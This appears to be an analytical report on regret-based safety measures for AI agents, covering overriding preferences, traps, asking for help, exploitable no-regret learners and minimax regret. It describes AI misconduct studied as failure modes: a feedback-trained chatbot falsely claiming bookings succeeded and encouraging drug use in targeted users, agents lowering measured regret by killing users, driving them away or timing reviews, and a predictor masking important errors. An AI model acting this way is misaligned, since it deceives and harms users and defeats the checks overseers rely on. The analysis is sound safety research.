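$$\mathrm{Reg}(a, R) = \max_b V_R(b) - V_R(a).$$

An agent overrides a person's reward function $R$ when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret for $R$. This definition distinguishes informing people from manipulating them. Suppose one advertisement tells a commuter about a season ticket that is worth 5 points to her, and another gets her to buy a useless face cream, which loses her 3 points. Both change her behaviour, but only the face cream advertisement leaves her doing badly by her own standards.

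Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the definition has no natural zero. It compares the agent's action with the best it could have done for the person, not with leaving them alone. Suppose a man's own choices will give him a life worth 300 points by his own reward function, and perfect planning would give him 400. Leaving him alone has a regret of 100, which may be high enough to count as overriding him. Taking control of his behaviour and pursuing his goals perfectly has a regret of 0, so it doesn't count. This is almost the reverse of what "overriding" ordinarily means.

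A developer could set the zero at the life the person would lead without the agent, as Kosoy's Hippocratic principle does in effect. Leaving him alone would then be acceptable, but the takeover would still count as a 100-point improvement. Armstrong and Mindermann say the definition doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination. If the person values running his own life, the developer has to include that in $R$ or add it as a separate constraint, because regret can't supply it.

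They also show that an agent may want to override someone who already plans perfectly. Suppose a life consists of 1,000 steps, each worth at most 1 point, and the best a woman can do by her own goals is 400. The agent is 99% sure that these goals would still be the right measure of her good after an override. It gives a 1% chance to the hypothesis that whatever goal it instilled in her would then be what she really wanted. So it looks for a goal that is trivially easy to achieve, worth the full 1,000 points if that hypothesis is true, and that still leaves her 396 points by her original goals. The override has an expected value of

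$$0.01 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 396 = 402.04,$$

which beats 400. Minimising expected regret leads to the same choice. If the agent gave the hypothesis a probability of only 0.1%, an override would still pay, provided it left her more than about 399.4 points by her original goals.

An observer who met her only afterwards would see her pursue an easy goal very successfully. The observer could not detect the override from her behaviour, which is consistent with her wanting that goal. The definition is therefore useful only to someone who already knows $R$.

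Changing people's tastes can also be an efficient way to lower regret measured by someone else's standard. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) studies a recommender that repeatedly shows a user a short menu. She picks an item with probability proportional to its current score, and her choices change the scores. If each menu contains two videos and all scores are equal, a video that appears on every menu gets half her clicks. If repeated viewing raises its score to four times that of its rivals, it gets 80%. If the recommender earns 1 unit for each click on that video and nothing for other clicks, its average income rises from 0.5 to 0.8 units per round.

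Agarwal and Brown prove that if users gradually forget old choices and tend to like what is familiar, a recommender's average reward over many rounds can nearly match what it would earn if users chose items in almost any fixed proportions it wanted. The regret in this theorem is the recommender's own. Its rewards could in principle represent the user's good, but Agarwal and Brown's examples are purchases and advertising revenue. The theorem does not establish how quickly real people's tastes change, but it shows that a recommender can have low regret while steering those tastes.

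### Keeping the person in the dark

If the agent never mentions the lake house, the woman compares the farmhouse with the flat and is pleased with her booking.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when it is rewarded for its users' approval. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error.

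In a study by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to claim falsely that a booking had gone through. In other conversations it cast doubt on whether the user should travel at all, or carried on as if it had never tried to book. The study didn't measure regret, but the same tricks would lower any regret score that relied on what the user said at the time. Lying about the booking makes the delivered value look higher, and disparaging the trip makes the alternative look worse.

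In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. Some rewarded it for encouraging the urges and the rest for giving sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Average regret can hide this. If 98% of users have no regret and 2% have a regret of 50 points, the average is 1 point.

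The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing safety data into the training and using other language models to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

The experiments show that this behaviour can emerge quickly, even in a model that starts out behaving well, but not how common it would be in practice. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, used language models to play all the users, and call their set-up in one setting unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give feedback like that of the simulated users.

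In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025. They had language models classify the conversations, without researchers reading them. They looked for conversations that might lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really hers, or act against her values, and then for signs that this had actually happened.

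Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%, or about 270. Many of the users who had acted against their values had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it, typically with remarks like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs, including elaborate conspiracy theories, still held them, even when they had ended relationships or lost money as a result. An agent penalised only for regret that people express would therefore not be penalised for most of the cases involving false beliefs.

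The contrast is partly a result of the method. Sharma and colleagues treated expressed regret as a sign that someone had acted against her values, so people who did so without regretting it were easy to miss. For false beliefs, the signs included actions the person took because of them. The classifiers also processed one conversation at a time, so someone who realised her mistake a month later would not have been counted as regretting it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think both figures are probably underestimates.

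They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these harms. Ratings were also above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs, but much lower when there were signs of actions against the user's values. We would expect this pattern if people can mark down only the harms they notice. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a better answer.

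Besides users' approval, training often uses rewards from a preference model, which predicts people's choices between responses. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference to the AI, generated 32 responses to each, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among them. The responses it chose were about as likely to support such deference as responses picked at random. So this model didn't favour these responses, as users apparently did, but it didn't select against them either.

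### Removing the judge

If the agent kills the person, no later self is left to give a verdict in the later-self test. In the earlier example, a person's probability of regret reaches 95% over sixty years. An agent that killed her after one year would keep that probability at 5%, or at zero if the test counts only the verdicts of people alive at the end.

The informed-choice test gives the person some protection. Suppose she accepts a lift in a car that the agent plans to crash, and the crash kills her. She would have stayed at home if she had known, so the game-tree proposal counts the outcome as regretted even though she is no longer alive to object.

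However, it doesn't catch every killing. If the agent will kill her whatever she does, and the decision under review is whether to have tea or coffee, learning this may not change her choice. How her earlier self learns of her death also matters. Someone who dies in her sleep after a pleasant evening can report only the evening, so the simulation has to supply the fact of her death separately.

Measured regret can also fall in a less dramatic way, when unhappy users leave and are no longer counted. Suppose an assistant has 100 users, 30 with a regret of 8 points and 70 with a regret of 1, for an average of 3.1. If the 30 unhappy users, like Alice, give up on the assistant, the average in a survey of those who remain is 1, even though the assistant hasn't improved.

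One remedy is to treat every missing verdict as a very large regret, say 1,000 points. The agent then has a strong reason to keep people alive, but sometimes too strong. Suppose a man wants an operation that has a 2% chance of killing him and would otherwise improve his life by 5 points. The risk of a missing verdict adds 20 points of expected regret, so the agent advises against the operation. The agent might also make it very hard for customers to close their accounts.

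A comparator fixed in advance works better if the person dies, because she doesn't have to judge the outcome afterwards. If the woman dies before her holiday, she gets none of the 10 points the lake house would have given her, so the agent's regret is 10. Regret should also include the value of the years she lost, which makes it far larger.

### Choosing when to count

The agent can also exploit the date on which its regret is measured. Suppose a cheap roof repair is worth 6 points in the first year but causes a leak that loses 20 points in the second, while a proper repair is worth 4 points in each year. After one year, the cheap repair has no regret and the proper one has a regret of 2. After two years, their totals are −14 and 8, so the cheap repair has a regret of 22. An agent that knows the date of the review can delay the harm until after it. An agent that chooses the date can pick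 a time when the person feels little regret, for example by asking an emigrant who misses home every winter how he feels in July.

Liang and colleagues' experiments with shopping chatbots show how much the timing of feedback can matter. In their study with 200 human users, half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on simulated hindsight. Each participant was assigned a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask about the products before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the service out of 5 immediately after deciding. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate was based on these returns.

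| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings hardly differed, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Liang and colleagues found that these ratings were a guide to true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but had no significant correlation with it for the one trained on immediate ratings. The difference carried over to other tasks. On a benchmark that tests whether models make things up, the original model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the one trained on hindsight 0.50.

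This is the best evidence so far that a later measurement can make low regret harder to fake, but most of the other ways to fake it were unavailable in this setting. The experimenters had fixed the products and the requirement, so the chatbot couldn't delete an option or change what the buyer was supposed to want.

The regret rate still misses some losses. A buyer who pays twice the lowest price for a suitable television has a true utility of only 0.5, but she learns nothing after the purchase that would make her return it. People who bought nothing received no further information and had nothing to return, so a chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would produce no returns. Its customers would have a true utility of 0, which is better than the −0.16 that immediate ratings led to, but a suitable purchase could have been worth as much as 1. Detecting that loss would require telling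 customers who bought nothing what they could have bought.

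## What harm can an agent do while its regret stays low?

Even if an agent can't tamper with the comparator, the person's preferences or the date of the review, it can do serious harm while its regret stays low. Low regret then does mean that the agent has earned nearly as much as the comparator, but a regret bound limits only the total shortfall, not how much of it falls on the few decisions that matter most. The usual kind of regret also leaves out the damage that an early action does to what the agent could have earned later.

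### Paying for important mistakes with trivial successes

In his Arbital essay on comparison classes, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two guarantees for a predictor. A batch guarantee means that the predictor does almost as well on average as the best predictor in the comparison class, provided that new questions come from the same source as the training questions. In practice they usually don't, so he prefers an online guarantee, which means that the predictor's total score is close to that of the best single predictor in the class for any sequence of questions.

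An online guarantee limits only total regret, so good answers can offset bad ones. Christiano imagines a predictor that is at least as good overall as any human, and much better than humans at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to them. It gains a point whenever it gets the detail right, and uses those points to offset the completely wrong answers it gives whenever somebody relies on it for an important decision.

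For example, suppose the predictor gains 0.01 points over a human on each of 100,000 trivial predictions, such as the last digit of a share price, for a total lead of 1,000 points. It then gets 500 medical questions wrong that the human would have answered correctly, losing 1 point on each. It still finishes 500 points ahead, so its regret against the human is −500.

Christiano considers this behaviour very unnatural and thinks designers shouldn't have to cope with it. But a predictor that is excellent at common questions and terrible at rare ones could get the same scores without being malicious.

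To fix this, he proposes adding comparators that may consult the predictor. One is a human who accepts its answers about share prices but uses her own judgement about medicine. She would score 1,000 points more than a human working alone, so the predictor's regret against her is 500. A guarantee of low regret against her would therefore rule out the behaviour.

Christiano himself calls this approach "unsatisfying". One weakness is that it protects only decisions that the human could have made better. If the predictor gives a wrong answer to a question that no human can answer, even with its help, no comparator does better, so the error adds no regret.

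The guarantee also allows some regret. With a million human-and-predictor teams as comparators, the logarithmic bound for prediction is about 14 points, ignoring constants, so the predictor could still get 14 medical questions wrong. Scoring important questions more heavily removes the credit the predictor gained on share prices, because a single 1,000-point error cancels all of it. But it doesn't reduce the number of errors the bound allows, because regret bounds are proportional to the largest possible loss in one round. The bound therefore rises from about 14 points to about 14,000.

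Wei Dai questioned Christiano about this in an online discussion. Dai argued that if a system's regret so far is 1,000 points below its proven limit, it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without breaking the guarantee, so repeating a question many times wouldn't ensure a correct answer. Christiano agreed that 1,000 bad results in a row were possible and that it would take 1,001 attempts to be sure of a good one, but he thought those attempts would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. He wanted the bound to guarantee a minimum level of average performance.

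Wei Dai then asked what happens if training doesn't use up the allowance. The remaining errors could come at any time after release, when people may be far too slow to correct a fast AI system. Its developers would then have to wait for human feedback and fall behind their competitors, or continue without enough of it. Christiano accepted this, and said that any machine learning system may need more training when conditions change. He was fairly optimistic that designers could reduce the human's part to answering very simple questions or remove it, and put the chance above 50% if his general approach to training worked at all.

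Christiano is right that a bound on the average is useful. A thousand errors among a million film recommendations would hardly matter. But the argument holds only if the system can make up for its errors later, which isn't always possible.

### External regret and policy regret

Suppose an agent operates a machine for 100 rounds. Running it normally earns 1 point per round. In round 1 the agent runs the machine without oil, which earns nothing and wrecks it, so no action earns anything in the other 99 rounds.

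External regret compares the agent's earnings with what the best fixed action would have earned from the payoffs the agent actually faced. Running the machine normally would have earned 1 point in round 1 and nothing after that, because the machine was wrecked by then. The agent's external regret is therefore 1. Policy regret compares the agent's earnings with what it would have earned by running the machine normally from the start. That is 100 points, so its policy regret is 100.

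Write $r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ for the payoff in round $t$, which may depend on every action so far. If the comparator is a fixed action $y$, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{ext}} = \max_y \sum_t \left[r_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y) - r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\right],$$

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{pol}} = \max_y \sum_t \left[r_t(y,\dots,y) - r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\right].$$

External regret and policy regret are equal when past actions don't affect present payoffs. When they do, external regret is hard to interpret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that it compares the agent with an impossible alternative, in which the comparator acts differently but the world still reacts to what the agent did. An algorithm could achieve low external regret by finding an action that makes every later option equally bad. They write that it would be "merely learning how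 to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation of external regret against an opponent who adapts.

Policy regret measures the right thing here, but Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always keep it low. Suppose there are two actions. Any agent must take one of them first with a probability of at least 1/2. If the agent starts with that action, it loses 1 point in every later round, whatever it does next. If it starts with the other, it loses nothing. The agent has no chance to learn which action to start with, because its first action determines all later losses. Over 100 rounds its expected policy regret is at least 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, yet its external regret is 0.

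Arora and colleagues also prove that an agent can limit its policy regret when the environment has a limited memory, meaning that an action stops mattering after a fixed number of rounds. One example is an environment with a small penalty for switching actions. The agent repeats each action for a block of rounds, long enough for the effects of earlier actions to fade, and learns from the block's average result. On the slot-machine problem, this turns a bound on external regret that grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$ into a bound on policy regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is 10,000 points instead of 1,000. The result doesn't cover the wrecked machine, because the effects of wrecking it never fade.

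Policy regret isn't necessarily the better objective, because an agent that considers how its actions affect later scores has a reason to influence the person who gives them. This may be why Christiano prefers guarantees that take the scores as given.

### Unknown traps

The wrecked machine is a trap, a state from which lost value can never be recovered. Kosoy uses two simple worlds to show why ordinary regret bounds fail when there may be unknown traps. In one world, action $a$ earns 1 point in every round, but taking action $b$ even once leads to a state that earns nothing forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. If an agent that doesn't know which world it is in first chooses $a$ with probability $q$, its chance of ruin is $1-q$ in the first world and $q$ in the second, so in at least one of them it is 1/2 or more. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent's expected regret in that world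 is at least about 500.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or by resetting it at intervals. Others measure regret in each period only from the state the agent is already in. An agent that wrecked its machine in the first period then has no regret in the second, because no agent could do better with a wrecked machine. Kosoy's measure of dangerousness would count the loss, since it includes what a better agent could have done with a working machine. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

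Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even a much weaker goal, asymptotic optimality, is dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck in a trap can qualify. They consider agents that are sure to become optimal in this sense in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and they assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to collect nearly maximal rewards forever.

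They show that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning unable to destroy itself. The theorem also applies to events that harm others, such as the agent burning down its owner's house.

Suppose the agent has stopped trying something, such as mixing two cleaning products. In some possible environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, mixing them once more would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent can't rule out that environment from its experience, and it must become optimal there too, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after every failure, so the agent tries everything infinitely often, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of starting a fire,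 the chance of avoiding a fire through 5,000 attempts is below 1%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

The theorem concerns an infinite future and doesn't predict when the fire will happen. It also assumes that the agent must become optimal in every computable environment, a requirement that designers don't have to impose. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that weighs its hypotheses by their probabilities and eventually stops exploring. A safe action always earns 0.5. A risky one earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the risky action once is worth 0.5875 on average, so the agent tries it. If it tries the action at round 100 and earns 0, the chance that the date will never come rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent chooses the safe action.

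This agent may miss a large reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Giving up in this way seems reasonable to Cohen and colleagues. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

### Asking for help

An agent can learn about traps without falling into them if somebody else knows where they are. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to a human adviser, who then acts in its place. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. At regular intervals, it picks one at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers, and delegates if not.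 It discards hypotheses that become too improbable.

The adviser must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability, but she can otherwise be quite bad at the task. For example, an adviser who runs the machine at a random safe speed still shows the agent which speeds are safe, and the agent can then work out which is best.

For an agent that plans about $h$ rounds ahead, Kosoy's bound on regret grows as $h^{3/4}$, and the bound on delegations grows as $h^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, the bounds for $h$ = 10,000 are 1,000 points of regret and 10 delegations. But one constant in the regret bound is the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply the bound by 1,000. The agent would then have to plan about a trillion rounds ahead before the bound ruled anything out. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but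 the proof doesn't show that it will.

The condition on the adviser is also demanding. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier essay on the method, allows for corrupt states, in which the adviser and the rewards become unreliable, but it still calls its requirements unrealistic for humans. If the agent's job is to prevent catastrophes, it makes little sense to assume that the adviser can already avoid them all. Kosoy later extended the method to advisers who have a small chance of causing a permanent loss.

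Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, Mentee, which is more likely to defer to a mentor when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee handles a much wider range of environments than Kosoy's algorithm, but it too needs a mentor who can be trusted not to cause a disaster.

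Real situations never repeat exactly, so an agent also has to decide when old advice applies to a new case. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) assume that advice that is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones. They represent each situation as a point in $n$-dimensional space, where distance measures how different two situations are. Before acting, their agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. If that situation is close enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random, which helps it learn the mentor's policy.

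Regret here compares the agent's score with that of a mentor who starts in the same place and then acts separately. If the agent falls into a trap in the first round and the mentor doesn't, the agent's regret is nearly the whole length of the run. Because the agent can lose up to $T$ points to a single catastrophe in a run of $T$ rounds, the total risk over the whole run has to shrink, not just the risk per round. For example, if the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over 10,000 rounds is 0.1%, it loses at most 10 points to catastrophes on average.

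Plaut and colleagues prove that their algorithm achieves this. Its regret and its number of questions both grow roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Both averages per round therefore fall towards zero, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient, but they fall very slowly when situations have many dimensions. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the formula gives about 32,000 questions for one dimension and about 534,000 for ten. The algorithm must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, and the mentor's policy must belong to a known class. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with some recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

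Unlike Kosoy's adviser, this mentor doesn't have to be safe, because the guarantee only compares the agent with her. This makes the theorem more general, but it also makes low regret less reassuring. If the mentor wrecks one machine in ten, an agent that does the same has no regret.

Experiments suggest that it is difficult for an agent to know when to ask for help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped past it and continued to the right wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor if it seemed to be in an unfamiliar situation.

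The best methods were simple. One had the agent ask for help when it wasn't confident in any action, and another had it ask with a fixed probability at every step. Some more sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut describes the results as moderate success at best. Asking with a fixed probability worked because an agent that had spent a long time on a level had probably missed the coin, and running to the wall did no harm in the meantime. This method would be much less useful if pursuing the wrong goal led straight into a trap.

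Plaut also considers the objection that an agent with bad goals would avoid asking for help. He largely accepts it, but says his approach is meant for training agents, not for catching them after release. An agent that is uncertain about its true objective has a reason to ask for help.

### How others can exploit a no-regret agent

Other people can also exploit an agent that has low regret. Suppose an assistant decides each day whether to buy a lunch that is worth 10 dollars to its user. It ignores the day's price and picks whichever option has done better so far. The seller charges 5 dollars for the first 50 days, so the user gains 250 dollars, and then charges 15 dollars for the next 50. Buying has the better record until the end, so the assistant keeps buying and the user loses the 250 dollars to the seller.

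The user ends up gaining nothing. She would also have gained nothing if the assistant had always bought or never bought, so its external regret is 0. If it had stopped buying when the price rose above $10, she would have kept the $250.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied how much another party can gain in this way. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most someone can earn by publicly committing to a strategy when the other side responds as well as it can. For the lunch seller, this is just under 10 dollars a day. Under mild assumptions, they prove that anyone facing a no-regret learner can earn almost this amount per round, whichever algorithm the learner uses. If the learner has only two options, nobody can earn more than this in the long run, which is consistent with the seller's average price of 10 dollars.

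With three options, others can sometimes do much better. Many popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an option whose past total payoff is well below another's. Suppose an assistant chooses an electricity tariff each day, and the supplier decides whether power will be cheap by day or by night. The table gives hypothetical payoffs in points.

| Tariff | When days are cheap | When nights are cheap |
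|---|---|---|
| Day tariff | user +0.1, supplier 0 | user −1, supplier 0 |
| Night tariff | user −1, supplier −2 | user +1, supplier −2 |
| Flat tariff | user 0, supplier −2 | user 0, supplier +2 |

The supplier can earn at most 0 if it has to commit to a strategy in public. Instead, it makes days cheap for 50 days and nights cheap for the next 50. The assistant uses the day tariff for the first 50 days and gains 5 points, which it loses over the next five days. It then moves to the flat tariff. The night tariff would now be the best choice, but it would have lost 50 points in the first half, and its total doesn't catch up until day 100. The supplier therefore earns 2 points a day for about 45 days, a total of 90, and the user gets nothing. The assistant's external regret is 0, because no single tariff would have earned more than 0 over the whole period.

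Swap regret does detect the problem. If the assistant had chosen the night tariff every time it chose the flat one, the user would have gained about 45 points. Deng and colleagues prove that nobody can earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. This is a good reason to prefer swap regret when an agent deals with other parties. But swap regret doesn't help with traps. The agent that wrecked its machine has a swap regret of only 1, because this measure also holds fixed the payoffs the agent actually faced.

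Braverman and colleagues had already found the same pattern in auctions in 2018. According to Deng and colleagues, the 2018 paper showed that a seller can earn at least as much from any no-regret buyer as the best single auction would earn, and can design an auction that earns more if the buyer is mean-based. The paper also gave no-regret strategies that a buyer can use to prevent the seller from earning this extra revenue.

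Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that for a broad class of mean-based learners, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence of actions that exploits the learner nearly as well as possible, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the exploiter knows exactly how the learner works. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, the problem is much easier, but the learner's regret bound then also limits how much it can lose.

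The hardness result gives users little protection. It concerns the hardest games and nearly perfect exploitation, whereas the electricity supplier did well with a plan simple enough to work out on paper.

A learner can also make mistakes strategically within its regret allowance. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes a learner that sets a limit on its own regret and tries to counter an opponent's attempts to explore while staying within it. For example, the assistant might sometimes choose the wrong tariff on purpose so that the supplier can't tell what the user wants. A regret bound permits these deliberate mistakes, which might help the user, as well as the ones Christiano's predictor makes against the person it works for.

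### Regret in language-model agents

Language models don't come with a regret bound, so researchers have to measure their regret. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), Park and colleagues tested pre-trained models on repeated decisions and in games with several players. In such tests, the sign of learning is a fall in average regret per round. An agent with a total regret of 10 after 100 rounds and 40 after 400 isn't improving, because its average is still 0.1 per round. Park and colleagues found that the regret of pre-trained models can still grow linearly like this.

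They therefore proposed a training loss based on regret, and showed that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can become online learning algorithms when trained on it. If an agent that makes purchases or negotiates learns a mean-based algorithm this way, it could have low regret in every test and still be as easy to exploit as the assistant with the electricity tariffs. Training on swap regret instead could make it harder to exploit, if the method works on full-sized models.

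## Does minimising worst-case regret protect against a wrong reward function?

External, policy and swap regret all take a reward function as given. If that function is wrong, an agent can have no regret under it and still seriously harm a person. One response is to have the agent keep several reward functions that might be right and judge each plan by its largest regret under any of them.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from an ordinary difficulty. A reward function needs a number for every action in every situation, and people find it very hard to put exact numbers on what they want. So the developer collects a set $\mathcal{R}$ of all the reward functions that fit what she knows so far, from rough limits set by an expert, a person's answers to questions, or observations of the person's behaviour. The agent then follows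 the policy

$$\pi_{\text{MMR}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\,\left[\max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi') - V_R(\pi)\right],$$

where $V_R(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if $R$ is the right reward function. The bracket is the regret of $\pi$ under $R$. An imaginary adversary picks the $R$ that makes this regret largest, and the agent picks the policy that leaves the adversary least to work with. If the chosen policy's largest regret is $\delta$, no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$ under any reward function in the set.

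A woman asks an AI agent to deal with her late father's attic, which is full of his papers. The agent can throw everything away or box it all up, but it doesn't know whether she mainly wants the space or mainly cares about the papers. Throwing everything away is worth 12 points if she wants the space and 0 if she cares about the papers, while boxing is worth 5 either way. These are the payoffs of the bold and safe options from the start of the report. To minimise its worst-case regret, the agent throws the papers away, because its largest possible regret is then 5, compared with 7 for boxing.

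Most people would probably want the agent to box the papers, which is what maximin would choose. Regan and Boutilier argue that maximin is too conservative in general, because it plans for the worst reward function even if no policy could do well under it. Their objection is fair, but the attic example shows that minimax regret isn't cautious in the everyday sense.

### Asking before acting

The agent could also ask her. Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret mainly to choose which questions to ask. The agent asks whether an action in a given situation is worth at least $b$ points, where $b$ is halfway between the current limits on that reward, so either answer halves the uncertainty about it. It asks about rewards that are very uncertain and that matter a lot, either to its current policy or to the policy the adversary would compare it with.

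In tests on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 situations and 5 actions and so 50 unknown rewards, the agent found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions. Its largest possible regret reached zero in fewer than 100 on average. Most of the rewards remained uncertain, and the total width of their intervals was still 67.8% of its starting value. A rival method that always asked about the widest interval cut the total to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of situation and action, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the agent asked about only 12% of the combinations.

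This is encouraging for anyone who has to work with a vague description of what a person wants. However, the answers came from a program that was always correct. A person might be inconsistent, saying on Monday that the papers are worth at least 3 points and on Tuesday that they aren't.

The true reward function was also within the limits from the start. The guarantee covers only the reward functions in $\mathcal{R}$, and if they all share a mistake, the adversary can't choose one that exposes it. If nobody considered that some of the papers might belong to a neighbour, the agent could have zero regret under every reward function in the set and still throw away the neighbour's deeds. The natural remedy is to enlarge the set.

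### When the set is too large

Turner (2022) shows what goes wrong with that remedy in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, but he first has to deal with a problem of units. Multiplying a reward function by 10 doesn't change which policy is best, but it multiplies every regret by 10. If the developer writes the "she cares about the papers" reward function on a scale ten times as large, boxing is worth 50 points under it instead of 5. The largest regret from throwing the papers away is now 50, so the agent boxes them, even though nothing about the woman has changed. If she can compare the two wishes herself, she can set a common scale, but a developer who learned one reward function from her emails and the other from a survey has no obvious way to do so.

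Turner therefore divides regret by everything that was at stake. If $V_R^*$ is the value of the best policy under $R$ and $V_R^{\min}$ the value of the worst, the proportional regret of $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{PropReg}_R(\pi) = \frac{V_R^* - V_R(\pi)}{V_R^* - V_R^{\min}}.$$

Normalised regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and stays the same if someone multiplies the reward function by a positive number or adds a constant to it.

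If the set contains both a reward function $R$ and its opposite, $-R$, the best policy under one is the worst under the other, so a policy with a proportional regret of $x$ under $R$ has $1-x$ under $-R$. The larger of the two is at least 1/2. No policy can therefore guarantee the person more than half of the possible improvement over the worst policy, and tossing a coin between the best and worst policies for $R$ already guarantees half. The two reward functions for the attic are opposites in this sense, because they rank the only two options in reverse order.

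Turner proves that the same limit applies whenever the set contains every reward function whose values lie between two fixed numbers, as long as the agent has a real choice to make. The guarantee is therefore worthless to a developer who assumes nothing about the person's preferences.

A developer can end up in this position even after watching the person for years. The essay *Normative assumptions* argued that someone who maximises $R$ behaves just like someone who minimises $-R$. If the developer assumes nothing about how people plan, both reward functions fit all the behaviour and both stay in the set. Minimax regret can therefore help only a developer who has already ruled out many reward functions.

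### Corrections that come too late

Turner's limit applies to an agent that never learns more. In practice, people can watch an agent make mistakes and correct it, and Turner considers an ideal version of this in which a supervisor can replace the agent's policy with the best one after $t$ steps. If the agent has stayed in situations from which it can get back to the start within $k$ steps, its proportional regret is at most

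$$1 - \gamma^{\,t+k}$$

under any reward function whatever. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later worth $\gamma$ times as much. At worst, the agent wastes the time before the correction and the time it takes to get back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a correction after 10 steps and a return trip of 5, the person loses at most 14% of what was at stake. If the correction comes after 100 steps, the limit rises to 65%.

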